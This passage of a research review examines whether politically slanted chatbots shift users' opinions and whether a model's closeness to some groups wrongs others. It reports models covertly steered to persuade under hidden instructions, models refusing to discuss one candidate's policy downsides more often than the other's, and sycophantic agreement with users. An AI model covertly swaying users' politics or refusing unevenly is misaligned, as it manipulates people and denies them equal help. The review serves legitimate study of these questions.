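To find out whether talking to a model changes people's opinions, Aldahoul and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they set down their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each of 1,523 American participants considered four policy proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers had picked the models with the most conservative and the most liberal survey answers. A randomiser then assigned the participant to one of six conditions:

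- a chat with a conservative-leaning or a liberal-leaning model that had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally (two conditions);
- a chat with one of the same models, steered by a hidden instruction to argue its side (two conditions);
- a chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had instructions to present both sides;
- no chat.

The chats lasted three minutes, and participants didn't know which model they were using or which way it leaned. Afterwards they said whether they supported or opposed the proposal. The odds ratios below compare the odds of taking the conservative side after chatting with a conservative-leaning model with the odds after chatting with a liberal-leaning one. A ratio of 1 means the model's leaning made no difference. The last row shows how many times larger the ratio was for steered models than for unsteered ones.

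| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Average shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered and unsteered chats together | 1.48 | 1.28 to 1.72 | 3.5 points |
| Unsteered chats | 0.98 | 0.82 to 1.17 | −0.2 points |
| Steered compared with unsteered chats | 3.36 | 2.46 to 4.61 | 10.6 points |

The 3.5-point figure averages a large effect in some chats with no detectable effect in others, so it depends on how many chats the researchers chose to steer. The second row is the relevant one for ordinary use. The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot were up to five percentage points more likely to share its preference, even when they only wanted information. The revised version, which tests this on participants recruited after a fixed cutoff date, no longer supports that claim for unsteered models.

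On the survey's gun control questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered about like the average strong Republican and GPT-4o about like the average strong Democrat. This gap made no measurable difference to the views of the people who talked to the models.

The interval for unsteered chats ends well below an odds ratio of about 1.56, which the researchers had decided beforehand was the smallest effect worth detecting. In the other two rows, the shift in points is close to 8.8 times the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. That would make the smallest effect of interest about 4 points, and the interval for unsteered chats would run from roughly −1.8 to 1.4 points. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average campaign advertisement moved votes by 2.3 points in lesser American races in 2018, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Votes and policy opinions aren't quite comparable,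 but an unsteered chat could be as persuasive as a presidential advertisement without this experiment detecting it.

The models may also not have expressed their survey positions in the conversations. Only 50% of unsteered conversations ended on the side of the model's measured position, compared with 60% of steered ones. If the models mostly listed arguments for and against, their answers had little slant, so the result doesn't show that people resist slanted answers.

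### Why an earlier experiment found an effect

More worryingly, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to a language model moved voters towards Joe Biden. During the 2024 presidential campaign, when Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges about him and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts instead. Everyone divided 100% between the two candidates before and after. Relative to the writers, people who had talked to a model moved 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden, depending on the model.

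The paper's better-known figure is that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This sounds much larger because it counts each person as a whole vote, so a one-point move is enough to change the category of someone who starts at 50%. Only 36 of the 695 participants changed category. Of the 66 who started out exactly neutral, 16 ended up leaning towards Biden.

The shift doesn't look like a general drift towards the middle. Trump supporters' share for Biden rose from 8.1% to 10.6%, but Biden supporters' share stayed at 93.1%, although they had just as much room to move towards Trump.

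The abstract stresses that nobody asked the models to persuade anyone. However, the instructions in the paper's appendix told them to include their "own subjective thoughts" on the candidates' policies in every reply, and not to reveal that instruction. An assistant that behaves as OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules now require would not volunteer such thoughts. The two experiments differ in other ways too:

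| | Potter and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues, unsteered chats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Two famous candidates | One policy proposal at a time |
| Instructions to the model | Give its own views in every reply | Stay on topic and behave naturally |
| What the model knew | Whom the participant favoured, and why | Nothing about the participant's position |
| Length | Five exchanges | Three minutes |
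| Outcome | Share out of 100, before and after | Support or oppose, afterwards only |

The studies may disagree partly because they measured opinion differently. A move from 20 to 25 shows up on a scale from 0 to 100 but not in a choice between two answers, which changes only when someone switches sides. But the models' instructions are the most likely explanation, because Aldahoul and colleagues changed nothing else between their unsteered and steered chats, and the effect went from undetectable to more than 10 points. Potter's models were told to have an opinion, though not which side to take.

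Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly in its replies and GPT-4 least, but the estimated effect was smallest for Llama 3 and largest for GPT-4, the reverse of what would be expected if slant produced the effect. However, the three estimates are too imprecise to rank, and among the neutral participants, stronger support for Biden in the replies went with larger shifts. Some Trump supporters reacted against a model that sounded like a Democrat, and 15 of the 312 ended up favouring Trump more than before. A model's slant is therefore a poor guide to how much it will shift people who disagree with it.

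Most other experiments use models set up to take a side. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a GPT-3 assistant set up to favour one answer. Both the texts and the opinions people gave afterwards moved towards that answer. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots told to persuade from a political stance influenced its 336 participants. Moderates who were open to other people's arguments seemed the easiest to convince, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, including Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, against videos of human advocates, but its chatbots also argue for an assigned position.

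This work is relevant when a developer or government decides to push a view, but it is much less relevant to the default answers that survey audits score.

### Whether users notice the slant

People see a political slant in models' answers when asked to look for one. In an American study, 10,007 respondents made about 180,000 comparisons between answers from 24 models to prompts on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. They saw one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. When the researchers told models to be more neutral, people saw less slant and, on average, said they were more interested in using the model.

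These judgements come from people. Other models were poor at predicting whether a person would find an answer biased, which is a reason for caution about the AI judges in the WildChat comparison. But people who see two answers side by side will notice differences that a user who sees only one won't. Readers can also find an answer slanted because it is right about a fact that one party disputes.

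A slant that users recognise may influence them less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic question on which they disagreed with most academic economists. The model was less persuasive to those who had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. By the same reasoning, users who think an assistant is neutral should be the most open to influence. But Aldahoul and colleagues found that participants who thought language models were more neutral did not consistently change their opinions more or less than others.

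A visibly partisan assistant may put off users who disagree with its slant instead of changing their minds, and they would then lose the other help it could have given them. In Potter's experiment, most of the Trump supporters who moved towards Biden liked AI more afterwards, while 32 who kept or strengthened their support for Trump liked it less.

### Worse help without any persuasion

A model can also serve some users worse without changing anyone's mind. Before their experiment with voters, Potter and colleagues asked 18 models, all since replaced by newer ones, about the good and bad effects of each candidate's policies on 45 topics. The models declined to describe negative effects 35.6% of the time for Biden's policies and 16.9% for Trump's. They declined to describe positive effects 15.8% of the time for Biden's and 21.0% for Trump's. A student who asked for the case against Biden's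 border policy was thus more likely to get no answer than one who asked for the case against Trump's.

Advice on how to vote is a more direct case. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, describes an analysis of several leading models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, around that year's Danish general election. The researchers first had the models answer the questionnaires that Danish media use to match voters with candidates. All the models placed at or left of the centre, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative. The researchers then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose.

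The models recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first for anyone. Some of the fictitious voters were probably based on candidates from those parties. If so, these models recommended the wrong party even when the answers came from a party's own politician.

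The models' recommendations favoured parties other than those closest to the models' own answers. An auditor relying on a closeness score would have expected too many recommendations for the Social Democrats and would not have predicted the advantage for Liberal Alliance. The models may have learned more about some parties than others, or parties with distinctive programmes may be easier to match. The university notes that most of the models learned mainly from English-language sources, so gaps in their information about Danish politics could distort recommendations as much as a political leaning could.

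### What nobody has measured

Both main experiments measured opinions right after a single conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of advertisements do. But Potter and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 argued people out of conspiracy beliefs and the change lasted more than two months.

People also return to the same assistant again and again. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by *d* points and that a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The total then approaches

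*d* / (1 − *r*)

If *d* is half a point, a shift small enough that the experiment on unsteered chats could have missed it, the total is 1 point when half of the shift persists (*r* = 0.5) and 5 points when nine tenths does (*r* = 0.9). Neither value of *r* comes from data. The formula also assumes that every conversation shifts users' views in the same direction by the same amount, which is doubtful for a model that takes a side in only some of its replies. Replacing these guesses with measurements would require an experiment that follows people for months.

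A change of opinion can also mean someone has learned something. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to check this by comparing opinion shifts after conversations with GPT-5 and other popular models to those in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens give their opinions before and after studying and discussing an issue. If a chatbot shifts opinions the way balanced deliberation does, its influence is harder to attribute to slant.

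The largest gap in the evidence is that no published study seems to have randomly assigned users to two models that differ in their closeness to a particular group, such as churchgoers or people over 65, and measured the effects on that group's members and on everyone else. Aldahoul and colleagues came nearest, by choosing models according to their survey positions and sorting participants by party. Pooling all the chats, they found that people moved about 6 points less when the model's position went against their own party. They had predicted no difference, and their pilot had suggested the opposite, so they want the test repeated before anyone relies on the result. There is no such result for older, widowed and very religious people, who had low closeness scores with all nine models in the first large audit.

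## Whether closeness to one group wrongs the others

Older, widowed and very religious people might have a complaint about a model whose answers differ from theirs, even if no experiment finds that it changes their minds. It is hard to say whether the complaint would be about the model's closeness to another group or about something that often comes with that closeness, such as worse advice or the lack of an alternative.

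Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that building AI around a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and that with powerful technologies this could become a form of domination. He reasons that people can reasonably disagree about how to live, and that even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. But his argument concerns what a developer builds into a system. A model can be closest to graduates without anyone having built it around a doctrine, so the argument doesn't show that closeness wrongs other groups.

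### Equal standing

People have equal standing when the institutions around them treat nobody as worth less than others or as a departure from the normal person. An argument from equal standing could run like this:

1. Everyone is entitled to equal standing in systems on which much of the public relies.
2. A widely used assistant that answers as one group would treats that group's outlook as normal and every other outlook as an exception.
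3. Treating people's outlook as an exception denies them equal standing.

If all three premises are true, the closeness wrongs the other groups whatever its effects.

The first premise is more plausible for some uses than for others. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI that helps shape major social institutions. He says that such systems must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights, and that their effects on the worst-off need particular attention. These norms clearly cover an assistant that a benefits office uses to advise claimants, but probably not one that suggests recipes.

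The second premise, that closeness to one group wrongs the others, is the weak one. Suppose two assistants both say that assisted dying should be legal, which is also what most secular respondents said in a survey. The first adds that a few religious people still object. The second explains why many thoughtful people, religious and not, think legalising it would endanger the sick. Both assistants get the same closeness score with every group because they gave the same answer, but only the first treats religious people as an exception.

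*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), a draft on whether language models can judge impartially, describes a version of the problem that does not depend on scores. A model that consistently appeals to rights, tolerance and inclusion may be expressing the professional norms of modern universities and technology companies. Those norms may be defensible, but calling the output unbiased would treat the morality of one time and place as the neutral standard for judging all others. On this view, the wrong lies in that claim of neutrality, and an auditor would have to read the model's explanations to find it.

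Some evidence suggests that models treat certain users as exceptions. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how well Llama, Gemma and Qwen models handle social norms in five English-speaking countries and 70 others. It concludes that the models treat Anglophone norms as the default, so people elsewhere have to supply context that Anglophone users don't need. Stating the value behind a norm improved the models' answers by 10.6 to 23.3 points for dominance, dependability and tradition, but by only 2.1 to 6.2 points for interpersonal conformity, which is close to the politeness the models recommend anyway.

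This supports a complaint about equal standing, because some users must explain themselves and others don't have to. But the complaint is about the extra work and the mistakes. If the models asked all users which country they live in before giving advice, nobody would have to explain more than anyone else, even if the default answers stayed just as close to Anglophone opinion.

### Representational harm

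Researchers use the term "representational harm" for demeaning a group, stereotyping it or leaving it out, as opposed to denying its members a job or a loan. The argument that closeness causes such harm has two premises. The first is that leaving a group out of a medium that millions consult harms its members, even if no decision about them changes. The second is that a model that is far from a group leaves it out.

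However, distance from a group's answers is a poor measure of how a model depicts the group. A model that opposed everything devout Muslims believe about family life would appear distant from them in an audit, even if it described their beliefs accurately and with respect. Another model could share most of their opinions and portray them as violent, yet not appear distant.

A model can also misrepresent the group it is closest to. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and Democrats, yet its near-certain approval of Joe Biden left out the Democrats who disapproved of him. Neuman makes the same point about moderate answers, which can hide that people's judgements form several clusters based on incompatible values.

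He also draws on a 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues, which found that many studies of bias in language technology report differences between groups without specifying the harm, the social structures involved or why the pattern should change. A closeness score is such a difference. To support a charge of representational harm, an auditor would have to find descriptions of a group that are demeaning or missing.

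So neither argument shows that closeness is wrong in itself. Both are about wrongs that can accompany closeness, but that a model could also commit without being closer to one group than to another.

### What might turn closeness into a wrong

One possible wrong is that the other groups haven't consented. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what could justify anyone's choice of the norms that an AI system follows. If we were certain which norms were correct, their correctness would be justification enough. But reasonable people disagree about the norms and about whether there is a correct answer at all, so the choice needs further justification. Supporters of democratic methods hope to provide it by giving everyone affected a say.

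Without such a say, the people who choose the norms might be exercising illegitimate authority over users or illegitimately coercing them. Steingrüber and Baum consider coercion the more promising charge, but they list four things that its supporters must show:

- an AI system's norms can really coerce its users;
- this coercion would be illegitimate;
- a democratic procedure would justify it;
- deferring to moral experts could not prevent it.

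Ordinary default answers usually fail the first condition because they don't coerce anyone. Someone who asks about abortion, dislikes the reply and closes the window has not been coerced. A pupil whose school requires them to use the assistant has a better case for claiming coercion, as does a claimant who can appeal against a decision only through an assistant that won't help with the appeal.

Power can lack legitimacy without coercing anyone, though. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as public recognition that a power is justified, and as a separate goal from making systems behave well. It cites social media as a warning, because private companies moderated what felt like all of human speech, and improving the systems did not by itself win public acceptance. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues for the same reason that the public, and not only companies, should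 write the principles used to train models.

These are serious objections to how companies make decisions, but they depend little on whether a model is closer to one group. An unaccountable company would still be unaccountable if it trained a model that was equally far from every group. And if citizens had chosen a model's principles in a fair vote, its closeness to one group would not be evidence that anyone lacked a say.

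An assistant's lean also matters more when it has many users, because any effects add up if it leans the same way in every conversation, while those of a thousand newspaper columnists with different opinions partly cancel out. A shift in opinion too small for an experiment to detect could therefore still decide a close election. But this assumes that default answers shift opinions at all, and the best experiment on unsteered conversations detected no effect.

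Worse service is the easiest wrong to demonstrate, because it doesn't require explaining how a chatbot influences people. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) asked chatbots matching questions in English and Chinese without naming a country, and examined which country's institutions the answers assumed. If a chatbot treats the language of a question as a sign of where the user lives, a Chinese speaker in Canada may get fluent, authoritative guidance that doesn't apply there. The study measured the chatbots' assumptions, not harm to users, and it can't separate the effect of language from the effects of translation differences or hidden instructions. Still, anyone who follows the wrong country's rules on rent or benefits has a complaint, whatever their opinions and whichever group's survey answers are closest to the model's.

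Finally, people who dislike one assistant can switch to another only if the others differ. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) includes diversity among models as one of eight ways to approximate neutrality. A socialist, a conservative and a Catholic assistant could each be far from neutral while the market as a whole served everyone. When Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models from different companies, all six were closer to Democrats by default, so a Republican who didn't tell the model his politics would have gained little by switching among them.

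This is the best case for treating closeness as part of a wrong, because the direction of the lean matters here as well as its consequences. But it is hard to hold any one company responsible, since each can truthfully reply that its model is only one of many and that it doesn't control the rest. De Bie's proposal to regulate against monopolies would suit this complaint, since it wouldn't order any company to change its model's answers.

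### Why no model can be equally close to everyone

The simplest defence of a model with a closest group is that groups disagree. In the earlier example, 90% of liberals, 60% of moderates and 30% of conservatives answered yes. On a yes/no question, OpinionQA's score is 1 minus the gap between the model's share of yes answers and the group's. No share can be equally close to all three groups, because a number can be equally far from at most two different numbers.

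Averages over many questions can be equal, but this may help nobody. Take two questions on which the groups are split as above:

| Model's share of yes answers | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on both questions | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 90% on the first, 30% on the second | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The second model is equally close to everyone on average, but it is further from moderates than the first model and no closer to anyone else. If unequal closeness were wrong in itself, the second model would be better in at least one respect, but it is hard to identify anyone for whom it is better.

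Some group has to be closest unless there is a tie, so merely having a closest group can't wrong the others. But that doesn't excuse the size of the gaps, or the same people repeatedly ending up at the bottom. People aged 65 and over scored low with all nine models in the first large audit. A ranking doesn't require the same group to score low every time, although the scoring formula probably contributed to this result.

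### Views that a model should not match

Matching a group's answers isn't a merit when the group is wrong. If a survey asked whether landlords should be free to turn away tenants of a particular race, and 30% of some group said yes, a model could raise its score for matching that group by saying yes more often, but nobody should want it to. Gabriel argues that we can't work out what we ought to do from what people already do or believe, because they could be mistaken. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) also warns that its own scores for matching national surveys don't show that a model is correct or that the survey answers are an ideal.

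*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes an objective floor and allows different values only above it. An obvious question is who sets the floor. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights, because people in many traditions support them for different reasons. But he notes that the rights with the widest support, such as protection from violence, rule out a limited class of actions and leave most questions open. Rights to goods and services would settle more questions but have less support. Such a floor would rule out the racist landlord but would not settle abortion, on which both sides appeal to rights.

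So some of a model's distance from a group can be justified. A developer has to show this for each question and can't assume it just because the group has a reputation for prejudice.

### Who decides which questions are factual

On questions of fact, the group closest to a model may be better informed than the others. Neuman notes that a model may look politically biased because it rejects a falsehood. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, and if it does, giving every side equal weight could require a model to repeat misinformation. People who are further from a model because it is right and they are wrong have lost nothing they were entitled to.

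The defence depends on being able to tell which questions are factual. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. It calls an answer merely reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.

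The two halves of each definition can conflict. A popular mistake would count as correct by the second half. A well-verified finding that one party rejects would count as correct by the first half, yet a rival answer would still count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues also allow further top-down restrictions, which raises the question of who imposes them.

Many survey questions also mix facts and values. Whether nuclear power is safe enough depends on how often reactors fail and on how much risk is acceptable, and engineers have special authority only on the first. Similarly, medical evidence can establish how often abortions cause complications, but not whether an embryo has the rights of a person.

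An auditor could ask people from several political groups to separate the factual and moral parts of each question before they see how any group or model answered, so that they can't choose classifications to suit the result. They would still argue about some classifications. Where they agree that a part is factual, experts can answer it and publish their reasons. The auditor would then score the model with and without the factual questions. If the model is closer to liberals only when those questions are included, and the experts' answers are sound, conservatives have little reason to complain. If it is still closer to liberals without them, liberals' superior knowledge of the facts doesn't explain the closeness.

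### Five standards applied to abortion

To call a default answer unfair, a critic needs an idea of what a fair one would look like. Imagine an assistant that always answers "it depends on the circumstances" when users ask whether abortion should be legal. These are the answers of three groups of equal size, in invented figures:

| | Legal in most cases | It depends | Illegal in most cases |
|---|---|---|---|
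| Liberals | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Moderates | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Conservatives | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| Everyone | 45% | 20% | 35% |

OpinionQA's formula gives the assistant, and two alternatives, these scores:

| What the assistant answers | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "it depends" | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.550 |
| Each answer as often as the population gives it | 0.775 | 0.925 | 0.750 |
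| Always the most common answer | 0.775 | 0.575 | 0.300 |

Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. The hedging assistant fails this standard because it never gives either of the two answers that together drew 80% of people. A model that met the standard perfectly would also be closest to moderates, and by a wider margin, so closeness to moderates can't be why the hedging assistant fails.

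A perfect match would be strange to use. Out of 100 users, 45 would read that abortion should be legal in most cases and 35 that it should be illegal, and someone who asked twice might get both answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, see a case for some variation, because any single answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations on one side. Variation makes the system fairer across all its users, but a person who asks once still hears only one side.

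Someone must also choose which population's opinions the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state whether they mean everyone, one country or region, or a smaller group. The choice could reverse the most common answer on abortion. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that power and institutions shape which opinions people hold and express. If so, a model that faithfully copies the distribution of opinions also copies the effects of that power.

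A model can't match the majority's answer here, because no answer in the table has a majority. The most common one is "legal in most cases", and a model that always gave it would score only 0.300 with conservatives. Only one person in five puts "it depends" first. But if everyone who takes a side would rather hear "it depends" than the opposing answer, a majority would prefer it to either alternative, by 55 to 45 over "legal" and by 65 to 35 over "illegal".

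Raters could produce this hedge without any rule from the developer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the rewards, the usual kind of reward model ranks answers as the Borda rule does. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, and drawing the other two equally often, the scores here are:

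- "it depends": (0.55 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.60
- "legal in most cases": (0.45 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.50
- "illegal in most cases": (0.35 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.40

The rule favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics object that it rewards blandness. An assistant trained this way would end up closest to moderates even though every rater's opinion had counted equally. Whether that is fair depends on whether people want the answer that offends the fewest people or one that takes a position, which can't be determined from the figures. A majority can also be unjust to a minority, as in the landlord example.

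Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that a society finds acceptable at a given time. If a user asks about abortion, answering only "It depends" fails this standard, because it doesn't explain what supporters and opponents believe, or why. That answer is also a position. Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views lie on the political spectrum like any others, and that taking no position can favour the stronger side.

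A reply that set out the main positions and the best argument for each would pass. But an auditor using a three-point scale might still record it as "it depends", which would give the same scores as in the first row.

This standard can overwhelm a user with long lists of views, and it can mislead by giving a weak view the same space as a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models have not done this well. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable, and could decide either way about an abortion ban with no exception to save the woman's life.

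A steerable model reflects the perspective a user asks for. Adapting to the user is the only standard that could make an assistant equally close to every group, because the assistant no longer gives everyone the same answer. A Catholic who asks for a Catholic account of abortion should get one, and an assistant that kept telling her "it depends" would fail her.

Guessing a user's values is riskier, because an assistant that inferred a user's religion and answered accordingly would give the wrong answer to a Catholic who supports legal abortion. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories hide such differences. Adapting may also deprive users of views that differ from their own. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that training on human ratings encourages models to agree with whoever is talking, so a system can represent many views overall and still show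 each person only one. Fisher and colleagues likewise credit systems that mirror their users with respecting choice, but not with being fair. The standard also doesn't cover users who reveal nothing about themselves, and most audits simulate such users.

Gabriel thinks the central task is to find fair principles for AI, not true ones, and he describes three ways to find them. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. On abortion, for example, most people might agree that an assistant should state the law and the medical facts accurately, though few would agree on a verdict.

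The second uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. People who didn't know whether they would be a woman with an unwanted pregnancy or a priest might well prefer an assistant that informs both without pressing a verdict on either. But the veil doesn't settle whether to count the unborn among those whose interests matter, which is much of what the dispute is about. Neuman adds that the results depend on further assumptions. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and concluded that average welfare should be maximised, while Rawls gave priority to the worst-off.

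The third route combines people's views using a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues show how much the choice of rule matters, using an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

| Rule | How it chooses | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | C |
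| Instant runoff | Removes the option with the fewest first places, then compares the other two | A |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority if the results form a circle | B |

All three rules treat every voter alike, but each picks a different winner. Organisers must also choose the voters. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consult everyone a system affects, or a representative sample. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an attempt to train a model on principles from public input, which required defining explicitly which public to consult.

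Some critics doubt that current methods offer a fair procedure. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither human ratings nor written principles make a model's answers on contested moral questions legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting norms into a model and don't determine who chooses the norms. A company can train on ratings from a citizens' assembly or from its own staff. They are right about the techniques, but their reply does not support companies that have used them without a fair way of choosing whose judgements to include.

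The hedging assistant might pass or fail this last standard, depending on why it was made cautious. If a fair assembly had asked for caution on abortion, the assistant's closeness to moderates would be a harmless side effect. Its replies would be the same if executives had chosen caution to avoid bad publicity, but they would lack that justification.

For a general assistant that knows nothing about its user, presenting the reasonable range of views seems the best default, with a fair procedure to set its limits and freedom for users to ask for one perspective. Of the first four options, only this one gives the material to disagree with any side to a person who asks once and says nothing about herself. It would not excuse vagueness about facts. A woman who asks whether abortion is legal where she lives needs to know what the law is, and Fisher and colleagues warn that a refusal can keep people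 from learning their rights.

### Whether the cause matters

Suppose two assistants give identical answers about abortion, all in favour of legal access. One company instructed its model to take that side. The other trained its model on whatever text it could find and never considered the subject. If both assistants give a user poor help with an essay against abortion, they fail her equally, and both companies owe her a better assistant.

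The causes of the closeness matter more to what it expresses. Rawls, whom Fisher and colleagues quote, described one form of political neutrality as a ban on anything "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another. A company that deliberately marginalises opponents of abortion shows them more disrespect, and is more to blame, than one that does so by accident. If it also advertises the assistant as neutral, it deceives them. But Fisher and colleagues point out that outsiders can't fully discern a decision-maker's intent and that consequences are hard to predict, so neither intent nor consequences provide a simple test of neutrality.

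A company's intent also affects whether the lean will last. A company that wanted the lean will probably restore it if later training weakens it, while one that didn't may correct it once somebody reports it. Users therefore have more reason to worry about the first company's assistant, even though both assistants have the same effects today.

However, deliberate closeness isn't always worse than accidental closeness. The diocese that commissioned a Catholic assistant for its parishioners chose that closeness and wronged nobody. A lean that a company produced by accident can do more damage if the company refuses to investigate it, since nobody has defended it and users have no one to object to. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling argue that developers must be able to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects. That requirement applies whether or not the company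 chose its model's lean.
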